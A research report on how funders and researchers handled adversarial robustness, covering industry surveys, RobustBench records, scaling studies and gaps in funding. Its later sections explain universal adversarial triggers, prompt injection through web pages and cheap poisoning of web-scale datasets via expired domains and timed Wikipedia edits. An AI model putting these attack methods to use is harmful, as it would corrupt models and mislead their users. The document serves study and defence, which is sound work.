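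Industry surveys are larger, though they come from companies that sell security products or advice. Of the 302 heads of cybersecurity surveyed by Gartner (2025), 32% reported attacks on AI applications through their prompts in the previous year, and 62% reported deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images that usually deceive people rather than models. In a Darktrace survey of concerns about AI (*Chapter 1* of the company's report), 61% of respondents chose the exposure of sensitive data, and 34% chose a category that combined poisoning with adversarial attacks. Because of that grouping, the survey doesn't measure how many respondents worried about adversarial examples.

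IBM's annual study of data breaches comes closest to counting incidents. More than 20% of 602 organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application (IBM, 2026), up from 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025). All the organisations studied had suffered a breach of some kind, so the figures do not apply to companies in general, and the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Incidents in which attackers reconstructed private training data cost the most, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injections at $5.89 million (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). Evasion was rare in the 2025 study, although four in five organisations were assessing the risk (ASIS International, *Global Data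 Breach Costs Drop*).

### Neglect or good judgement

Companies may have spent little on image robustness because they did not understand the danger. Only five of the 28 organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that answered the question lacked the tools to protect their systems. Many security analysts assumed that Google or Facebook had already made their widely used software resistant to attack, while others expected their AI service supplier to deal with the problem. A defence that everyone expects somebody else to pay for may go unfunded even when the danger is real. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks.

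Evasion is also hard to notice. A successful attack on an image classifier produces a wrong label, but classifiers also mislabel images when no one is attacking them. The respondents who reported errors in self-driving vehicles could not tell whether they had seen an attack. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) warns that adversarial inputs still break systems that process images, but HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems and has reason to stress the danger.

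The practitioners' explanations suggest that many of them had judged the risk sensibly. They talked about who could reach their inputs and what an attacker would gain, as a threat model should. The low figures for outside access in the 2023 survey support their judgement. So do IBM's findings, since an attacker who can get in through a badly configured cloud service has little need to calculate a perturbation. All 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to attacks on machine learning, which suggests that the others had more urgent things to spend money on.

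The evidence suggests that most companies were right to do little about bounded perturbations of images but neglected machine-learning security more broadly, especially poisoning, which practitioners feared but had few means to prevent. The surveys provide much less evidence about businesses whose products interpret pictures that strangers can influence, such as cars, face recognition and the moderation of uploaded photographs. Kumar and colleagues interviewed few or no such businesses, and about 9% of the participants in the 2023 survey worked in the car industry.

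Google's early contests therefore had little to do with what most companies said they needed. Its researchers, like university groups, studied images because the problem interested them and their field. This changed when AI companies began to sell language models that accept text from anyone and read documents written by strangers. Attackers could now reach the inputs easily, and they could use ordinary language instead of calculating changes to pixels. Only two organisations had ranked adversarial examples first in 2020, but five years later almost a third of Gartner's respondents reported attacks through prompts. The practitioners had been right about the systems they ran in 2020, but their answers would have been a poor guide for a funder choosing research that companies would need by 2025.

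## Whether and why interest in image robustness fell after 2020

Researchers publish more papers on adversarial examples now than in 2020, but far fewer of them compete to defend image classifiers against bounded perturbations, the field's central problem when GARD began. That competition seems to have peaked in 2020, during GARD's first year and before Open Philanthropy made the grants described above.

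### The number of papers and their share

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many early defences, kept a list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019. About a year later, the home page of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, mentioned more than 2,000 papers on the topic (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*). Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda continued the list and had added another 2,806 entries by 1 September 2026.

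The 2025 total exceeds the 2020 total by at most 11,700 papers, or about 2,400 a year over just under five years. The continuation has since grown by about 2,900 a year. If the true total in late 2020 was 3,000, the earlier average falls to about 2,200 and the later increase is larger. The number of papers per year therefore rose, although it could have peaked and dipped within the five years.

The change of method in 2025 adds some uncertainty. The Waseda group trained a program on Carlini's list to recognise similar papers by their wording. The program searches arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and keeps every paper that it scores at 40% or higher. In tests, it ranked a paper from the list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But most new papers on arXiv have nothing to do with adversarial examples, so even a low error rate can inflate the total. For example, if it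 checked 200,000 unrelated papers and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, it would add 1,000 papers to the total.

A topic can also gain papers while its share of attention falls. Suppose it has 1,000 of a field's 50,000 papers in one year and 1,200 of 100,000 a few years later. Its number of papers rose by a fifth, but its share fell from 2% to 1.2%.

Adversarial examples probably became a smaller share of deep-learning research even as the number of papers on them grew. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that the number of deep-learning papers on arXiv had grown almost sixfold in five years, or about 43% a year. A topic had to grow just as fast to keep its share. The cumulative totals for 2019 and 2020 suggest that roughly 1,000 new papers on adversarial examples appeared in the year between them, though both totals are minimums. If that estimate is right, annual output has since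 nearly tripled. If deep learning grew sixfold again over the same period, the topic's share fell by about half.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years for work on adversarial examples. A simple program found just over 10,000 (1.6%) that might concern the subject, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that might concern defences. The 1.6% is a direct measure of the field's share of papers, but it is an average over the decade, so it doesn't show whether that share was rising or falling.

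Published reviews suggest that research was still growing in 2021. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) called the subject "more active than ever" and found more than 400 papers at six leading conferences and journals in three years. Even at the machine-learning venues, most of the papers used image models for their experiments. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that publications on tables of data, such as records of network traffic, increased steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. That literature is small, but if image research slowed at the same time, the cause may not have been specific to images.

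Surveys can also make research appear to decline. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted attack and defence papers cited in surveys of AI security. Attack papers had outnumbered defence papers since about 2016, by the widest margin in 2021. The gap narrowed after 2022, but surveys take time to write and publish, so they are bound to leave out recent papers.

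### Images and language in the 2026 list

The papers that Waseda's program found for August 2026 show how the subject has changed. Of the 40 that scored at least 90%, at least ten concern systems that work only with pictures, judging by their titles, and three concern only language models. Among the 25 that scored between 60% and 69%, about ten concern language models and three or four concern only pictures or video. The program gives higher scores to papers that resemble those on Carlini's older list, which probably contained more research on images. It may therefore miss some papers on new attacks on language models, and it probably makes images look more important than they now are.

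Research on images has also moved away from small photographs and bounded perturbations. The August papers cover clothing that hides people from cameras, attacks on object detection in aerial images, and printed patches that disrupt robots. Many others study models that take both images and text, so they don't fit neatly into either group. Only a few titles mention adversarial training. There is plenty of interest in image robustness if every paper with images in its experiments counts, but much less if only new defences for standard image classifiers do.

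### The CIFAR-10 record

The RobustBench ranking gives a clearer view of the narrower problem. Its organisers test each defence with AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, and lower the score if someone finds a stronger attack. They exclude defences that rely on randomness or block the attacker's calculations, since these often seem robust when they aren't. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 75 defended CIFAR-10 models from 45 papers, tested with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel.

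The table below groups those papers by the year in each model's label, which is usually the year the work first appeared. The last column gives the highest robust accuracy reached by the end of each year. The 2018 score comes from the earlier version of the ranking.

| Year | Papers | Models | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 5 | 5 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 16 | 21 | 65.87% |
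| 2021 | 10 | 25 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 5 | 10 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 5 | 7 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 4 | 7 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 73.71% |

The number of papers fell by more than two thirds between 2020 and 2022, and by May 2026 the ranking still had no entry newer than 2024. This is the best evidence here that interest in defending image classifiers declined, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers choose whether to submit their models, and may not bother if they can't approach the record. The organisers may also have become slower to add models.

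Tougher testing could explain part of the decline. In late 2020, RobustBench listed several defences, some from leading conferences, that kept less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, including one from the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations that scored 0.26%. Once researchers could identify such defences in advance with a free test, they had less reason to submit them. The drop in entries could therefore reflect fewer weak papers as well as less interest.

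The best score rose by almost 22 percentage points from the 2018 defence by Mądry and colleagues to October 2020, and by less than eight in the next four years. The 2019 record came from a method that added unlabelled pictures to the training data. There was no new record in 2022, but in 2023 a paper raised the record by about four points using training pictures from improved image generators.

Progress on ImageNet, which has larger photographs, was fastest after the supposed loss of interest. With a limit of 4/255, the best score rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 38.14% in 2020. It then reached 47.60% in September 2022 and 59.56% in February 2023, partly because researchers used newer kinds of network. Progress has nearly stopped since, and the highest score in the ranking is 59.68%, from a December 2023 paper.

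Scores near the top depend on how the models are tested. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 62.12% for a 2024 ImageNet model that Croce and colleagues list at 58.92%. Croce and colleagues accept new attacks that lower a score, so their figure may come from a stronger test. A more effective attack can erase a claimed improvement of a point or two.

### What more computing power could achieve

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how far larger models and more data could improve adversarial training. They wanted to know why adversarial robustness remained unsolved on such a simple dataset. Ordinary classifiers were almost perfect on CIFAR-10, while the best robust accuracy before their study was 71%.

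They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures. The pictures came from seven versions of image-generating software, which let the researchers vary how closely the pictures resembled real CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, a ten-step attack altered each picture, making every round about nine times as expensive as ordinary training. The researchers then fitted the results to a formula like those used to predict the performance of language models:

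$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines errors on ordinary and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E vary with the quality of the images and estimated the other values from their experiments. The formula was also accurate for two sets of images that they had not used to fit it.

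Their results showed that earlier researchers had made their networks too large and trained them on too little data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder among networks of this type scored 71.59%, about one point higher, using the same amount of computation. Training a larger network for longer gave the record of 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The same formula predicts that further gains from adversarial training will require far more computation, and that accuracy will level off at around 90% however much is used. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, matching human accuracy would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that 25,000 of the fastest chips then available would need 3,000 years to perform them. Their own best model took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so matching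 human accuracy would require up to a billion times as much computation.

These projections go far beyond the experiments. A formula fitted to runs of up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations may be badly wrong at 10<sup>30</sup>, although two other ways of fitting the results led to similar conclusions. The projections also assume the same general method of training. A more efficient method could reduce the computation needed, and the researchers called for better algorithms.

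To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 classified these pictures. On average, the people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy on the attacked pictures would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

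The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures to be invalid because they no longer matched their original labels, either showing no clear object or seeming to show something else. About 39% of the invalid pictures led the model and most of the people to the same wrong answer. A model that answers "deer" for a picture labelled "horse" has not made an obvious mistake if people see a deer too. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

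The human comparison is suggestive but weak. It involved only three people, all from the research team, and assumed that they would make no mistakes on the pictures the model got right. The attacks were also designed to fool the model. Attacks designed to fool people could probably reduce human accuracy further, so the 90% figure does not measure human robustness under attack.

No entry has since passed 73.71% on the ranking. The next-best entry, from June 2024, modifies a network of the same design after training and scores 73.10%. Another 2024 entry has a lower robust accuracy, 69.71%, but classifies 95.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, which makes it a better compromise for some uses.

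### Slow and expensive progress

Researchers may have left because the problem had become unrewarding. In a 2024 talk on the field's lessons, Carlini said that adversarial examples remained largely unsolved after years of work and thousands of papers. A 2025 paper by Javier Rando, Carlini and others argued that progress had been slow even on simple problems such as small changes to images, and that poor testing had often held it back. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than 30 published defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective.

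The fall in interest coincided with slow progress. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the record rose by less than one point, while the number of papers in the ranking fell from 16 a year to five. Competing also took more computing power. Leading methods added up to 50 million artificial images to the dataset's original 50,000 training images, and the 2024 record used 300 million. A doctoral student with one or two graphics processors could no longer expect to beat the leaders with the same approach.

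But slow progress can be a result of lost interest as well as a cause, because improvements take longer to find when fewer people work on a problem. In 2023 the CIFAR-10 record rose by more than four points and the ImageNet record by 12, yet the number of CIFAR-10 papers in the ranking stayed at five. This suggests that results alone did not determine how many people took part. Researchers may have stayed away because the gains depended on computing power they lacked, or because they had moved to other work.

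### Doubts about bounded perturbations

Some researchers had questioned the problem itself before the ranking existed. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unconnected to a particular security threat, since real attackers seldom need to keep their changes tiny. In a 2019 essay, Catherine Olsson similarly distinguished adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from the threats that deployed systems face.

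By late 2020, the RobustBench organisers felt the need to answer the question "Why is Lp-robustness still interesting in 2020?" Lp-robustness is resistance to bounded perturbations. Security was only one of their reasons; they also said that robust models could be easier to interpret, could adapt better to new tasks and might withstand other kinds of change.

The evidence for these wider benefits is mixed. Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage to an image, but they also give an example in which it hurt. In heavy artificial fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of pictures correctly, while three adversarially trained models managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* found robust CIFAR-10 models 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures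 than ordinary models of the same design. A company that rarely sees attacks has little reason to accept that loss, and the surveys of practitioners found few people who had seen an attack.

The criticism came too early to explain the decline by itself. Gilmer and colleagues published theirs two years before the number of papers in the ranking peaked, and Olsson published her essay a year before the peak. Doubts can take time to spread, especially when students have already started their theses. But someone could hold such doubts and still support the research. Olsson herself later investigated most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, whose purpose was AI safety.

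The doubts may have changed which image problems researchers studied more than they reduced work on images. Research on clothing that hides the wearer from a camera avoids much of the 2018 criticism, because the attacker has a clear aim and doesn't need an invisible change. The 2026 papers on such attacks suggest that some researchers who lost interest in bounded perturbations kept working on images, or that newcomers took up the more practical problems.

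### The pull of language models

Language models gave researchers a new target that was easier to justify studying than image classifiers, because anyone could attack one by typing. Researchers could apply the same skills to both. Kolter, for example, moved from image classifiers to chatbots.

Two papers from 2025 show how directly the research carried over from images to language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked much the same question about text that Bartoldson and colleagues had asked about images. They attacked models of many sizes, mostly by adding a short string to the end of the input, and then trained the models on successful attacks. Without this training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained, though by less against larger models.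 Howe and colleagues cite two image studies, including Bartoldson's, as evidence that scale alone would not solve the problem for images.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a method for proving that image classifiers are robust and applied it to filters that detect harmful requests to a language model. The method averages a model's answers over many randomly altered copies of the input. For one filter based on GPT-4o, it guaranteed robustness only to changes of about two tokens, or pieces of text, on average. The old problems with testing defences also recurred. Against an attack tailored to the whole system, four published defences without randomness blocked between 0% and 2% of attempts. Defences with randomness seemed to block more than 60%, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness merely made successful attacks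 harder to find. Athalye and colleagues had exposed the same weakness in image defences in 2018.

The practical importance of language models, and the supply of problems no one had tried, probably did more to draw researchers away from image classifiers than the difficulty of image robustness did. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and test, and warn that another decade of work might bring little real progress. For example, people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, while a label on a picture is usually right or wrong. Researchers who left image classifiers mainly because of the difficulty would have had little reason to choose language models.

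Yet language models probably did not start the decline. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Kolter's team published its attack on chatbots in 2023. By then, the number of papers in the CIFAR-10 ranking had already fallen from 16 to five. Language models had attracted researchers before ChatGPT, so they may have contributed earlier, but they better explain why interest in image defences did not recover in 2023, when the defences' scores improved again.

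### The end of funding

The loss of funding from GARD and Open Philanthropy cannot have started the decline, because the number of papers in the ranking fell while both were still paying. GARD's university teams started in December 2019, and the count peaked at 16 in 2020. It fell to ten in 2021, when Open Philanthropy awarded most of its robustness grants, and to five in 2022, when GARD and most of those grants were running. GARD wound down in 2024, when most of the three-year grants from 2021 were also due to end.

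Open Philanthropy's grants cannot have caused the earlier rise in interest, because the first came in January 2021. GARD could have contributed to the peak only if its teams worked quickly or prepared papers while bidding. Most of the 2020 papers probably grew out of interest and funding that predated GARD.

Image robustness research also continued to receive some money from other sources. The US Department of Energy, which had no part in GARD, funded Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory could afford experiments that few universities could match, and the group set the record in 2024 as the other programmes were ending. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) acknowledges support from two philanthropic funders, the Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could therefore still find support for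 work on adversarial examples, though these cases don't show how much was available.

The number of papers might have fallen faster without GARD, so the decline during the programme does not prove that its money had no effect. GARD may even have caused part of the fall, because DARPA wanted work on larger photographs, object detection, sound and video. A team that took up those problems could have stopped entering a CIFAR-10 ranking while continuing to work on adversarial robustness. The drop in entries could then be mistaken for a loss of interest, when DARPA had succeeded in changing what the team worked on.

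Funding may also have mattered more at the end of the decline than at the beginning. The ranking has no papers from 2025, the first full year after GARD. But by then researchers also had the 2024 study's discouraging projections, a record that took substantial resources to beat, and ample work on language models. Each of these would lower the count, as would the loss of funding, and four papers a year are too few to separate the effects. A better test would be whether researchers whose GARD contracts and foundation grants ended in 2024 left the subject faster than others who worked on image defences without that money.

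## What the funding left neglected

Every funder has to leave most subjects out, so a gap in one programme is weak evidence that anyone neglected the subject. A charge of neglect should pass four tests:

1. Funders excluded the topic or gave it very little money.
2. Nobody else filled the gap in time.
3. The topic later proved to matter, either because people attacked real systems this way or because researchers showed that they cheaply could.
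4. Funders could have foreseen this from what was public when they made their choices.

Under the second test, a funder is not at fault for leaving a topic to someone better placed. The fourth test is meant to avoid judging funders with hindsight. By 2023 anyone could see that language models needed protection, but DARPA made its main choices in February 2019, when it called for bids for GARD, and Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in 2021. DARPA could also have changed course later, because it planned to revise GARD's list of attacks during the programme.

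### Text and language models

GARD treated work on text as optional. Robin Jia, one of the thirteen researchers who received Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, had a clear record of work on text. In 2017 he and a colleague had used adversarial examples to test models that answer questions about a passage. His grant was 5% of the total. Other grantees may have spent some of their money on text, since Open Philanthropy let them change direction, but neither funder made text a priority.

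A clear warning came in August 2019, four months before GARD's teams started work. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings, or triggers, that would mislead a language model whatever text came with them. They searched for the trigger t that solves

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, f(t;x))\big]$$

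Here x is a text from a dataset, f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger t comes before x, ỹ is the answer the attacker wants, and L is a loss that falls as the output gets closer to ỹ. Most attacks on image classifiers compute a new change for each picture, but a trigger works on many inputs, so one skilled person can make a trigger that anyone can use.

The team started with a repeated word such as "the". They worked backwards through the model to estimate which replacement words would lower the loss most, tried the best candidates, and repeated the process. Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, three models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it did, they were right about 90% of the time, but adding the word "nobody" cut that to 0.5% or less. The team had not used the third model to find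 that word.

Some of this damage came from flaws in the data. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training examples, so the models had learned a shortcut that the trigger exploited. The result for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is harder to dismiss. Given a meaningless string of six tokens, it produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 outputs. The team had built the string for the smallest version of GPT-2, but it also produced such statements in 58% of outputs from a version three times the size.

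Wallace and colleagues also described an attacker who alters a web page so that a search engine or home assistant reading it gives a malicious answer. This attack resembles the prompt injections that companies were reporting by 2025. Anyone who read the paper could have foreseen the weakness, although few people in 2019 expected language models to become such widely used products. Open Philanthropy is therefore easier to fault for poor foresight than DARPA, because it had two more years to notice and was specifically worried about highly capable AI. DARPA wrote its call before the paper appeared, but several earlier papers had already described attacks on text.

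Other organisations did some of the missing work. Redwood Research tested adversarial training on text, and the later rounds of IARPA's TrojAI included language tasks. None of this produced a dependable defence before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025, Howe and colleagues wrote that more than a decade of research had yet to produce a reliable defence against adversarial attacks. They tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Size alone sometimes helped a great deal. In one task, their attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in a family and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but in another task, a model more than 50 times larger was easier to attack. Attackers still had the advantage over adversarially trained models, but it shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues thought defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

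More funding for text robustness in 2019 could plausibly have produced better tests and a larger group of experienced researchers by the time companies needed them. It might not have solved the problem, since image robustness received the money and remains unsolved.

### Changes that are not small

Funders supported some work on attacks that go beyond bounded perturbations. DARPA, for example, paid for a dataset of printed patches. But most research on defences still focused on bounded perturbations, as Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) complained in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They gave the example of advertisers who alter their adverts to get past software trained to block earlier ones.

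Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. They had to invent four of the attacks, because few existing ones were strong, fast and widely applicable. Two of the new attacks add fog or snow to a picture and adjust it to mislead the model. For each attack A, the team measured a model's accuracy at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and calculated a score:

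$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy the researchers obtained by training a standard model against that attack. A score near 100 therefore means the model is about as accurate under the attack as one trained against it. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that the listed models were not trained against.

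| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against largest-pixel-change attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Limit on largest pixel change, small | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Limit on largest pixel change, large | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Limit on total change | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds of limit | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

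The most important result is in the second and third rows. Training with a larger limit improved the score that researchers usually reported but made the model worse against everything else. A funder or reviewer who looked only at that score would have rewarded the less robust model.

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", which is harsher than their figures support. Training against attacks with a limit on the total change more than tripled the average score. That was still well short of the results against attacks that models had trained on, where they scored above 80 and often above 90. Training against two kinds of change took twice the computation and added almost nothing. Adversarial training was not the only option. A method that mixes random alterations into the training pictures raised another model's score from 13.2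 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

Open Philanthropy reimbursed $2,351 for this study. The researchers also acknowledge NSF and the Simons Foundation, and did part of the work at OpenAI, so the reimbursement probably covered only a fraction of the cost. Still, the study exposed a fault in the field's main measure, and Open Philanthropy's contribution was less than 1% of its typical robustness grant.

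Others continued the work. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) addressed the theory, and *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites a 2023 benchmark for defences against several attacks at once. But RobustBench still ranked defences by their resistance to one kind of change at a time, and a researcher who wanted a visible result had good reason to compete there. The shortage came more from how researchers scored defences than from which subjects funders chose.

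### Attackers with realistic means

Artificial snow widens the range of changes, but a real attacker can't place each snowflake where it will do most damage. DARPA raised the broader problem in 2019, objecting that attack research often assumed unlimited resources. It asked GARD's teams to consider "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows little about a system and cannot send it test inputs, and noted that researchers had rarely studied them.

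Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, investigated what attackers do in practice. Standard attacks rely on gradients, which are the results of a backward calculation. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose software detects phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

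The 9,000 phishing pages would not include any that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have been confident that those pages were safe. An attacker who could compute gradients would aim to make such a page. The data were also limited to one company and one month. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted at the end of their conference talk that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

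Later researchers have relied on this finding more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it in discussing software that detects intruders on computer networks. The paper adds that outsiders can neither inspect these models nor query them freely, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on these systems, but they are not new data on how often such attacks occur.

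Academic research paid little attention to how much money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Counting queries can miss differences in that time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 but submitted first and may have spent much less time on its attack. DARPA also planned to count queries in GARD, so the program's measures would have missed the same difference.

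Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be useful even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That makes DARPA's plan to begin with weaker attackers look more reasonable, as long as nobody mistook success in the early tests for security against all attackers.

Research on real attacks was partly neglected, but funders could not have fixed this with money alone, because researchers needed companies to share records of those attacks. Companies often have commercial and legal reasons to refuse. The gap was visible as early as 2020, when practitioners told researchers that they worried about problems other than the ones researchers were studying.

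### Systems that contain a model

A model is usually one part of a larger product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as attempts to learn the system's behaviour by sending it many inputs. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its verdicts, so an attacker may not find out which attempt worked or why. Testing attacks on the final model alone in a laboratory would therefore overstate the danger to the whole system.

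Testing only the model can also understate the danger, because an attacker may be able to bypass it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) warns that adversarial examples are only one method available to attackers, and that it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed systems. DARPA had left ordinary cybersecurity out of GARD.

Companies spent heavily on ordinary cybersecurity but were less prepared for attacks that combine a weakness in a model with one in the software around it. For example, a prompt injection matters far more if the model that reads it can also send email. The causes of AI breaches in IBM's 2026 study also suggest that the connections between models and other software deserved more attention.

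The omission had practical reasons. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers rarely get access to a real system and struggle to build a realistic copy. DARPA wanted GARD's results to be public and general, and work on complete systems tends to be neither. Such work nevertheless passes all four tests. In 2025, five years after the published warning, DARPA turned to combined attacks on complete systems with SABER.

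### Poisoning data from the web

Together, GARD, TrojAI and SAILS covered poisoning, backdoors and the privacy of training data. Poisoning as a whole was not neglected, and researchers had published hundreds of papers on it by 2023. However, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these papers usually assumed the attacker could alter the training data, and they investigated whether an attacker could do so in practice.

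One attack on training data exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and leave users to download the pictures themselves, to avoid the cost and legal problems of copying billions of pictures. Some of the domain names later expire. An attacker can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new picture.

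Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 408 million pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, they bought expired domain names from ten of them and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They did no harm because they returned an error message instead of a picture.

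They also tested on their own computers whether so little poison would have an effect. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. In 60% of trials, a model trained on the altered data gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers wanted. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

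The second attack targets Wikipedia, whose text many developers use for training. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers use copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying follows a regular order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article and make a false edit just beforehand. The copy keeps the false version even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

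Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the first attack. In one dataset, the only suspicious website belonged to someone who bought expired domain names to show adverts. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they examined only a few thousand of its 5.6 million websites. The attack was a real danger and cheap to carry out, but there is no evidence that anyone had used it.

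Dataset makers had known for years how to prevent the first attack. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of face pictures from the early 2010s, came with hashes, short codes that can be used to check whether a file has changed. Almost all the programs for downloading these collections ignored the hashes, and most later datasets didn't provide any. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted their hash checks, but three large datasets published later still lacked them. The checks also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized.

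Funders paid for research on what poisoned data does to a model but gave too little attention to how it gets there. Seven of the nine researchers who eventually filled this gap worked for companies, including Google and Nvidia, but their work came late. By 2020, when practitioners named poisoning as their greatest fear, developers had been distributing datasets as lists of web addresses for a decade.

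### Audio, attack research and shared tools

Funding did not neglect audio and video, because DARPA required GARD's teams to work on audio, video or both. Researchers had already made sounds that mislead speech transcription by 2018, so DARPA was encouraging a small existing literature. There is little evidence that such attacks became a serious problem.

Attack research fails the second test, because other funders paid for plenty of it. NSF supported Athalye's team and some of the work by Wallace, Kang and their colleagues, and company researchers produced many more attacks. GARD's rule against new attacks therefore mainly hurt GARD itself. It was still a poor rule, because Athalye's team had warned a year earlier that a defence must also withstand attacks nobody has developed yet.

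It is harder to judge whether the funding neglected shared tools. DARPA paid for their upkeep during GARD, but such funding normally ends with the programme, so its end was foreseeable. DARPA gave some of the tools to a Pentagon office in 2024, but that alone does not show who would add new attacks or fix faults.

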